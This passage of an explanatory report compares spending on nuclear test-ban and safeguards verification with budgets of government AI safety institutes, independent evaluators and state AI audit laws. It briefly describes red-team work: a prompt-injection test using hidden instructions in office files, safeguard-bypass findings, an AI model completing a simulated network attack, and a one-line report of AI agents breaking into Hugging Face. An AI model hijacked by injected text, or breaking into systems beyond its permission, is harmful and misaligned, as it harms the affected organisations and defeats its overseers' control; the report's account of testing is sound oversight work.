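Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so a difference of two units means the ground moved about a hundred times as much. If the areas were circles, the data centre located the 2006 test to within about 17 km and the 2017 test to within about 6 km. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 km², so even the 2006 estimate was precise enough for inspectors to know where to look. The CTBTO attributes the improvement partly to new stations and partly to the greater size of the 2017 explosion, so the two figures alone cannot show how much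 the extra investment achieved.

The network has continued to pick up much weaker events at the same site, including more than 50 aftershocks of the 2017 explosion by late 2023. The CTBTO cites measurements of radioactive gases after the 2006 and 2013 tests as proof that they were nuclear. When a test leaks no gas, governments have to rely on the seismic signal and what they know about the site.

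Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that the system can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions, which the treaty also bans. Their weak signals reach only a few stations and are easy to lose among small earthquakes and mining blasts. A country could weaken the signal further by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which absorbs part of the shock.

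If the network detects nothing, that is therefore good evidence that nobody has carried out a test as large as North Korea's, but much weaker evidence that nobody has set off an explosion of a few tonnes. If one government accuses another of a very small test, the stations' data may not settle the matter. The treaty provides for inspectors to look for gases, fresh cracks and buried debris at the site, but these inspections are not yet available. More stations would lower the detection threshold somewhat, but not to zero.

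### A frozen budget and ageing stations

Members traditionally let the CTBTO's budget rise only with inflation (zero real growth), but in November 2025 they adopted zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which allows no increase for inflation. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership in Passing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2025), a press notice about the country that chaired the budget talks, mentions "widely disparate views" on the size of the budget. Some members wanted to cut overheads without affecting station maintenance and training.

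With inflation of 2% a year, the freeze costs the CTBTO about $3 million in purchasing power in 2026 and about $5 million in 2027. To soften this, members gave up $12.4 million of a $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023 that would otherwise have been returned to them. They set aside $9.9 million of that $12.4 million for sustaining the stations. They also agreed to use any further savings for the stations and for training, according to *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2025). The $9.9 million slightly exceeds the loss to inflation over the two years, but it is one-time money, and the stations already needed extra funding before the freeze.

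The need comes from the age of the equipment. The oldest stations have been running since the network began, and some use even older national equipment. The CTBTO has kept major items running longer than planned, but it now says it can't keep operating equipment past its useful life. In 2025 it worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate parts of the network and finished 13. At 13 a year, one project for each of the 307 certified facilities would take nearly 24 years, a long time for electronics often exposed to salt air or extreme cold. The CTBTO also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to.

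The network still delivers most of its data. In 2024 the certified infrasound stations provided 97.5% of the data they should have, and the stations that sample particles provided 95.5%. The primary seismic stations, which matter most for detecting an underground test, provided 87.8%, and the hydroacoustic stations 84.5%. Gaps of this size would hardly affect the detection of a large explosion, which many stations would record, but they matter more for a small one that perhaps only a few stations are close enough to detect.

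Members of the CTBTO's expert advisory group on finance worried about how the freeze would affect the stations, and the EU shared their concern in May 2026. In its *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (European External Action Service, 2026), the EU warned of growing "technical debt", meaning replacement work that piles up because nobody has paid for it. It still supported the proposed 2027 budget. The EU has also given more than €36 million in voluntary contributions since 2006, but that is under €2 million a year and could not make up for a shortfall in the main budget.

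Late payment is a bigger immediate problem than inflation. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's assessed contributions, down from about 94% or 95% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. If assessed contributions covered the whole budget, about $22 million was unpaid, several times what the freeze costs in a year. Members may still pay much of this, but the loss from inflation is permanent. A member that hasn't paid within a year of the request loses its vote, a stricter rule than the IAEA's, but Mayhew and Höfter note that some countries have owed money for many years.

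### Paying for a treaty that is not in force

The treaty requires its verification system to be working on the day it enters into force. A global network takes years to build, so the signatories had to start before the last ratification. The secretariat began work in March 1997, and member states have since paid for nearly the whole system the treaty describes. States that have signed but not ratified also pay.

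The CTBTO's provisional status also adds costs and delays. The CTBTO needs an agreement with each host country so that it can bring in equipment without paying tax or waiting for customs. Of the 89 hosts, 50 have signed one, and 42 of these agreements are in force. The CTBTO has found that repairs can take much longer and cost much more without an agreement. The data centre is also still in what the CTBTO calls provisional operation. Its plan for full operation has seven phases, and in 2025 staff were still drafting the tests for the sixth.

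In return, governments have had a shared record of every announced nuclear test since 2006. Ordinary earthquake observatories would also have detected the North Korean explosions, but without the CTBTO, smaller countries would have depended on what the larger powers chose to tell them. By the end of 2025, 22 countries also had agreements with the CTBTO to use its data for tsunami warnings, and the gas detectors proved valuable after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

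The members still disagree about how well to maintain a system whose treaty may never take effect. Some argue that the stations exist only to show that the network works, and that the CTBTO should not maintain them fully until the treaty takes effect. Others reply that neglect would cost much more later and that the data are already valuable.

Cost alone is a weaker argument for full maintenance than it seems. An average station costs about $104,000 a year to operate and, judging by past capital spending, perhaps $2 million to rebuild. Closing one would therefore save enough to rebuild it after about 19 years, and the treaty has gone 30 years without entering into force. Rebuilding could well cost more, though, and a government might not offer the same site again. The stronger reason to maintain the stations is that governments use the data now.

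## What do governments spend on AI safety and security institutes?

Governments budget for their AI institutes in their own currencies and financial years, and some publish only a total for several years. Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does, although most of the leading AI developers are American.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year ending March 2026, and it plans £60 million a year from then until March 2030.

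DSIT says this will "maintain current operations", but £60 million is 9% less than the £66 million the institute had in 2025/26, and the plan doesn't adjust for inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a 16% cut in real terms. The institute might still manage the same work if part of the £66 million paid for one-time items, but DSIT gives no breakdown.

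Of the nine lines in DSIT's research plans, only AISI's and one other are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The other is Britain's contribution to EU programmes, where DSIT expects its costs to fall anyway. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, already gets about twice as much as AISI, and its budget rises from £130 million to £145 million.

DSIT describes its figures as a guide, and it can move money between years or take it from programmes that don't deliver. By November 2026 there was no sign that the institute's budget had changed much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which fits £60 million at current exchange rates.

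AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's staff at more than three times that of its American counterpart, and its funding at almost six times rather than eight. The lower funding ratio may come from dividing pounds by dollars without converting them, which gives roughly the same figure.

The institute also has access to computing power that its own budget doesn't cover. It has advertised priority access to £1.5 billion of public computing, but that is the value of national machines it shares with university researchers, so the figure doesn't show what AISI spends or how much computing time it gets. The government is paying separately for a twentyfold expansion of these machines, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

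AISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, and it can't stop a release. Its influence comes mainly through the rest of government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

### What the British tests involve

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network. The attack begins with finding out what is on the network and ends with control of all of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

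A long chain of steps is a hard test because a single failure can end the attempt. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and has to stop when it fails. If it succeeds 90% of the time at each step, it will complete all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts. To complete them in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did, it needs a success rate of about 96% at each step. A small improvement in reliability at each step therefore greatly increases the share of attempts that succeed.

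The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can carry out the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, because no defenders were watching it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

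Much of the cost of such a test probably comes from setting it up. Engineers have to build the network, put weaknesses into it and make sure the attack is possible. They can then test the next model on the same network for little more than the cost of computing time. But once models complete the attack regularly, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, and the institute has to build a harder test. The IAEA also has to replace cameras and seals as they wear out, but a scale that weighs uranium correctly today will still be suitable in ten years.

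AISI also looks for ways around a model's safeguards and reports them to the developer. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre, as Transformer points out. This is some evidence that the larger budget buys more, though the American centre shares its results with developers in confidence, and they may have fixed problems it found without crediting it.

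### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows it. This report uses CAISI because the budget documents all use the older name.

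According to NIST (2026), CAISI had voluntary access agreements with three frontier developers by March 2026. The agreements waive the usual terms of service so that CAISI's testers may try to break a model's safeguards. CAISI has similar agreements with AISI and with research groups that lend it private tests.

CAISI's work includes testing models' general skills, such as programming and mathematics, and their ability to help someone attack computer systems or make chemical or biological weapons. It also tests Chinese models soon after they appear. In one project, staff built a copy of an office software suite, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether instructions hidden in the files could hijack an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Another CAISI system searches for such attacks automatically by keeping the most successful ones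 and varying them.

CAISI leads a taskforce on security questions whose members include the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies employ their own specialists, so a nuclear or biological test may involve people whom CAISI doesn't pay. The United States therefore spends more on testing AI for security risks than CAISI's budget shows.

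Transformer notes that neither the government nor developers are legally required to act on CAISI's findings. In 2026 the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier, and Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

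The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

### Ten, eleven or twenty-eight million dollars

Several figures for CAISI's budget are in circulation, and they measure different things.

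| Amount | Fiscal year | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| up to $10 million | 2026 | The amount Congress set aside for CAISI |
| $11.0 million | 2026 | The base NIST uses in its own planning |
| $27 million | 2027 | The request, as House committee staff describe it |
| $28.0 million | 2027 | The request, as NIST describes it |
| $20 million a year | 2027 to 2032 | The limit in a bill that would put CAISI into law |

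For fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for its AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was to expand the work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors, lists a planned increase in CAISI's funding "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M" in fiscal 2027. Neither the directors nor the committee staff explain why the $11.0 million base is $1 million more than Congress set aside.

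There is the same $1 million difference in the figures for all of NIST's AI work. The US House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives $56.0 million for that work in fiscal 2026, when Congress had asked for at least $55 million. NIST most likely spends about $1 million of its general laboratory money on CAISI and counts it in both totals. That fits the $55 million minimum but is harder to reconcile with the $10 million maximum for CAISI, unless the maximum covers only the expansion that Congress asked for and not work that CAISI was already doing. The $10 million is the figure for what Congress provided, and the $11.0 million is what NIST counts as the centre's cost.

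The gap between $27 million and $28.0 million is easier to explain. NIST asked for $17.0 million more for AI, with $16.053 million to expand CAISI and $0.947 million for adjustments to the existing base. Adding only the expansion to $11.0 million gives about $27 million, and adding the full increase gives $28.0 million. The adjustments equal 1.7% of the $56.0 million for all of NIST's AI work, so they look like an allowance for higher pay and prices across that work. If so, $27 million is the better estimate of what CAISI would have.

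Either sum would be a large rise for CAISI, while the administration wants to cut NIST's laboratories by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. About $11 million of the new money would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them. The money would also support 34 new posts, or about $470,000 per post. That is well above a government salary, so a large part of the increase must be for other things, such as computing time and contractors.

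### What Congress has decided

By mid-November 2026 Congress had not decided CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies by 32 votes to 28 (Bloomberg Government, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested.

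The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the same group of agencies, against $77.3 billion in the House bill. CAISI is far too small for these totals to indicate its share. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said when it would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

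The two chambers have not yet agreed, so a stopgap law keeps the government running until 11 December. Such laws mostly continue the previous year's funding. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have about $2 million for the 72 days the law covers, and it could hardly hire for 34 posts that Congress may not approve.

A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, so that a future administration could not simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year. An authorisation only sets how much Congress may later provide, and the money has to come through the yearly spending bills. The $20 million is less than the administration has requested for the first year.

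The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million a year. He withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on the number of technical experts CAISI may hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supports a higher amount, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

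Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources. He said that experts who can test these models earn far more in private companies, so the government needs to attract them for limited "tours of duty". At an earlier hearing, he had said that CAISI should focus on the legacy work on AI standards, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. Testing a frontier model costs far more than the meetings and drafts needed to write a standard, because it takes engineers and a great deal of compute.

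### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force, a taskforce that coordinates existing agencies. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The taskforce answers to the president and his chief of staff.

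The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. Its charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Force therefore has no new power to inspect models or fine developers, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a regulator. Press accounts of the announcement mention no budget.

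The more immediate change for CAISI is whom it reports to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre still has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and the Force could at most recommend improvements in February.

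### The European Union

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which says the office has more than 125 staff. Only some of them work on safety, because the office writes guidance and supports European AI companies as well as supervising the largest models. The Commission pays for the office from its own budget, so the office's cost is hard to separate. One identifiable part is a 2025 tender, worth €9.08 million over three years, for outside technical help on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI.

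The office has been able to use its legal powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. If this material doesn't settle whether the provider follows the rules, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, which can include its source code.

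The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine providers that refuse access, whereas developers face no fine for refusing AISI or CAISI. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the office's powers don't yet cover every model that Europeans use.

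### Other national bodies

Spending on the remaining institutes is harder to estimate because many of them are part of a research centre or agency that also does other work.

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also deals with cybersecurity and computing skills. The institute publishes guidance on evaluating AI systems and attacking them to find their weaknesses. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and imposes no fines, so the institute has little to enforce.

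South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which CAISI still lacks. The science ministry holds the power to investigate and fine companies.

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The government had started the centre two years earlier with S$50 million for research on technologies such as privacy protection, so the sum covers more than AI safety.

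Canada's 2024 budget included C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened that November. The same budget put C$2 billion into computing power for Canadian researchers and companies. An institute that can use national computers may need less money of its own, so its budget alone can understate its resources.

Australia announced in late 2025 that it would open an institute early in 2026, with A$29.9 million in funding. Its role is to test AI systems and advise the regulators that already enforce consumer, privacy and safety law, so it cannot issue fines itself.

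India's institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other partners. It belongs to the "safe and trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI programme. In 2024 the government set aside ₹204.6 million for that part, about 0.2% of the five-year programme's budget of some ₹104 billion. Most of the budget goes to computing power, start-ups and other ways of building an AI industry.

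France created its institute in early 2025 without founding a new organisation. It links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's office for defence and security and the economy ministry steer it jointly. The four members already had staff and laboratories, so France could start quickly, but the cost is spread over several budgets.

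China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association brings together universities, state research institutes and laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and speaks for them abroad, but it has no regulatory powers. China's binding checks on AI services come from the Cyberspace Administration, which requires companies to assess and register many of their systems before offering them to the public. An estimate of Chinese spending on AI oversight would have to include that agency's work, whereas no regulator in Britain or the United States does a comparable check before release.

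### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China were not members. At the end of 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network is a forum rather than an organisation like the IAEA. It has no treaty or scale of contributions, and each member pays for its own part in the work. At the first meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million in grants for research on AI-generated content, not for a joint budget or an inspectorate.

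The institutes' most practical work together is joint testing, in which several of them test the same model and compare results. They do this partly because small differences in method can change a score, and partly because a model that is safe in English may be less safe in another language. The IAEA compares its laboratories similarly, but it funds them to stay consistent year after year, while an AI institute can drop out of a joint test whenever its government has other priorities.

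### The figures side by side

The table gives amounts in their original currencies. A dash means the table has no figure for that body, which may still have a budget.

| Body | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Yearly budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Ministry's plan |
| US CAISI | up to $10 million | fiscal 2026 | Set aside by Congress |
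| US CAISI | $28.0 million | fiscal 2027 | Request, not approved |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million | three years | Tender for outside help only |
| Canada | C$50 million | five years from 2024 | Pledge |
| Singapore | S$50 million | from 2022 | Funding for the host centre |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | announced in 2025 | Pledge |
| India | ₹204.6 million | five years from 2024 | Share of a national programme |
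| Japan, South Korea, France, China | – | – | Costs sit within other bodies |

Adding up the amounts column would give a meaningless total, even after converting the currencies, because the amounts cover different periods. The British government's 2025 headline figure of £240 million for AISI is the table's £60 million a year over four years. Comparing it with CAISI's $10 million for one year makes the ratio between the two budgets look four times as large as it is. Canada's C$50 million is about C$10 million a year. The American bill's $20 million a year would total $120 million over six years, but the bill itself would not provide any money.

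Dividing a pledge by its number of years gives a fairer but still rough figure. A new institute usually spends little in its first year, while it hires, and more later. Governments can also cancel or delay the later years of a pledge, as DSIT reserves the right to do. The safest comparison uses each body's funding for the current year, which for most of the institutes in the table can't be worked out from a multi-year total alone.

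## Who else pays for nuclear verification and AI testing?

The IAEA, the CTBTO and the AI institutes do only part of the checking in their fields, and others pay for the rest. Fuel plants weigh their own uranium before inspectors arrive, and AI companies test their own models before any institute sees them. A fair comparison should count only spending on checking. It should leave out a plant's armed guards and a company's research on future models, which may make the world safer but don't help outsiders check whether anyone has kept a promise or what a model can do.

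### Plant operators and national authorities

Operators do most of the measuring in nuclear safeguards at their own expense, and each country's nuclear authority pays for its own part of the reporting. In many countries this authority is the nuclear regulator, which also handles reactor safety, so the cost of its safeguards work is hard to find in its budget.

Operators don't usually report what they spend on accounting for nuclear material, so only a rough range is possible. If the roughly 1,400 locations that the IAEA covers each needed an average of half a full-time post, at €100,000 a post, the total would be €70 million a year. With two posts each, it would be €280 million, well above the €171.4 million that members pay for IAEA verification. The average number of posts could be low, because many of these locations are universities or hospitals with a few grams of material.

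Only part of this money is an extra cost of verification, because a plant that sells enriched uranium would weigh such an expensive material anyway. The extra cost comes from more frequent stocktaking, reports and production time lost while inspectors work.

### Regional inspectorates

In the European Union, a second set of inspectors checks the same plants as the IAEA. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) gives the European Commission the power to inspect civil nuclear material, and operators report directly to the Commission. The Commission pays the inspectors along with its other staff, so the inspectorate's full cost is hard to separate.

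Argentina and Brazil have a smaller joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which they set up in 1991 to inspect each other. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) covers 75 facilities, where the agency made 112 inspections and another 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs. The agency has only 23 permanent staff. Its 100 inspectors work for the nuclear industry in the two countries and inspect plants in the other country part-time.

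ABACC's annual report contains no budget, but its staffing gives an idea of the cost. In 2024 ABACC called up 55 of its inspectors for 1,222 days in all, roughly the working year of five or six people. Together with the permanent staff, this is equivalent to fewer than 30 full-time posts. At the IAEA's average of €130,000 per post, they would cost about €3.7 million a year, though pay is probably lower in Rio de Janeiro, where ABACC has its headquarters. This estimate excludes cameras, seals and laboratory work.

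A single operation can disrupt such a small budget. Between April and September 2024, the operator of Brazil's Angra 2 power plant moved spent fuel into dry storage, and ABACC inspectors had to be there almost continuously. The agency's annual report gives two figures for the rise in its inspection effort that year, nearly 40% and 60%. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and had 98 inspectors on its list.

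Adding ABACC's inspections to the IAEA's would count some of them twice, because the two agencies carry out many inspections together. They also share equipment, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil. Their spending can still be added together, because each agency pays its own staff.

### Gifts to the IAEA

The IAEA's regular budget covers inspections, but the Agency depends heavily on outside help to develop new methods and equipment, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. Much of this help comes through member state support programmes, in which a government gives money, lends experts or opens its facilities for training and field tests. There are 24 active programmes, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. Its *DIS Programme* lists 26 development plans for safeguards that need such support.

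Individual payments can be small. Belgium gave €109,000 for monitoring Iran's nuclear programme and €100,000 to help countries with their own nuclear accounting, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium supports civilian nuclear development through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. Separately, it gave €200,000 for a system to analyse uranium samples on site, which Belga's *Belgium gives extra funding to prevent nuclear proliferation* describes as useful in places such as Iran, where samples are hard to ship out.

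The total of such gifts is uncertain. According to the IAEA's accounts, voluntary payments to the whole Agency fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4%, in 2024, which implies that about €248 million remained. Most of this went to work other than verification, such as nuclear security and aid projects. The part for verification may also pay for items that the Agency's plan already lists as unfunded, so adding it to the plan's total could count the same money twice. Lent experts and free laboratory time may never appear in the accounts as money. An expert lent by a government for a year saves the Agency around €130,000, judging by the average cost of its own staff.

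### Monitoring stations and secret budgets

Host governments pay for some CTBTO stations, mainly the auxiliary seismic ones. The average station under contract in 2020 cost about $104,000 a year. At that rate, the 110 certified auxiliary seismic stations would cost their hosts about $11 million a year, but the real figure is probably lower because seismic stations are simpler than most of the others. Governments also pay the scientists who study the CTBTO's data in their own countries.

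Some countries have their own systems for detecting nuclear tests. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center does this work, and American navigation satellites carry sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion in the air or in space. After North Korea's first test in 2006, American intelligence announced that air samples had confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. Intelligence agencies also look for secret nuclear plants. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an underground enrichment plant at Fordow, which IAEA inspectors then visited.

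The cost of this work is mostly secret. The United States publishes one total for its National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, and keeps the breakdown classified. If, for illustration, 1% of that went to finding nuclear tests and secret nuclear plants, it would be $765 million, several times the CTBTO's budget. Counting the whole cost as spending on international verification would be wrong, because governments would pay for much of this intelligence without any treaty, to learn what their rivals have, and they decide for themselves what to share. However, the IAEA and the CTBTO would find less without it.

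### What AI companies spend on their own tests

AI companies do most AI testing themselves. Frontier developers publish long reports on the tests they ran before a release, but these reports rarely include what the tests cost. The companies pay for staff to design the tests, outside specialists to try to misuse the model, and compute.

Headline figures for safety spending are a poor guide to spending on testing, because they cover far more than that. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control future systems, but disbanded the team within a year. Even if OpenAI had kept that promise, most of the computing power would have gone to research rather than testing.

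### Independent evaluators

Outside groups also test models, sometimes before release. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model deceives the people who use or supervise it. Both are small compared with the companies whose models they test.

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free compute and free access to models. Grants fund much of independent AI testing. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors, awarded METR about $17 million. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating an initial fund of more than $10 million for research that includes better ways to test models. Some of the money for independent testing therefore comes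 from the companies being tested, even when no company pays for a particular result.

Free access to AI models saves evaluators money, but permission to test unreleased models is worth far more to them. In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts each of 200 tasks ten times, and each attempt uses two million tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies charge. At $10 per million tokens, the four billion tokens would cost $40,000, which is less than one engineer's salary for a year. An unreleased model has no price, and no one can test it without the company's permission.

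### Audits by law

American states have begun to require or regulate outside checks on AI companies. California's choices matter most because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Illinois has gone furthest, with a law signed on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

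The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the plan and the rest of the law. This is closer to nuclear verification than most AI testing is, because it compares the company's conduct with a commitment. But the company writes much of that commitment itself, so an auditor could find that it had fully followed a weak plan.

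The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other, as well as payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

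A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If an audit took ten specialists three months, at $300,000 a year each, their pay alone would be $750,000, not much less than the maximum first penalty. Either sum is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so the law probably relies more on the embarrassment of breaking it. Illinois will also divide its own costs of running the law among the large developers.

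California has started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which forces a developer to have an audit. One creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 nobody may carry out an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without being on it. The other sets up a voluntary, higher grade for "independent verification organisations" that can show they know how to assess AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the main conditions:

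- Auditors may not have an interest that would be likely to impair their objectivity, or review their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months.
- Verification organisations must report every year on any funding that affects their independence.

Companies still have a reason to pay for an audit, because a court may take it into account if someone sues over harm from a model. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the laws and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

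On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register by 1 December 2027, more than a year before the law's deadline. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on whether large developers should have to accept a verification organisation on site, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Two members of Congress from different parties have circulated a draft under which the federal government would license the auditors that developers hire, DLA Piper (2026) reports.

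### The promise to embed evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something similar a few days before Newsom's order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). An evaluator inside the company could see how staff make decisions and test models during training, which a visitor with a few weeks' access can't do. Independent evaluators had already proved useful in August, when METR published its investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

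The pledges are voluntary, so either company could legally limit or end the access. Evaluators who work every day beside the staff they assess may also come to share the company's views. California could reduce the risk of withdrawn access by making the arrangement compulsory, but that would do little to protect the evaluators' independence.

### Who pays the checker?

| Checker | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Penalty for refusing access |
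|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspector | Member states, by a fixed scale | The IAEA, though a state can reject individuals | Report to the Board and possibly the Security Council |
| Government AI institute in Britain or the United States | Taxpayers | The government | None |
| Auditor under the Illinois law | The developer | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| METR | Mostly donors, with free access and compute from developers | METR and the developer, by agreement | None |

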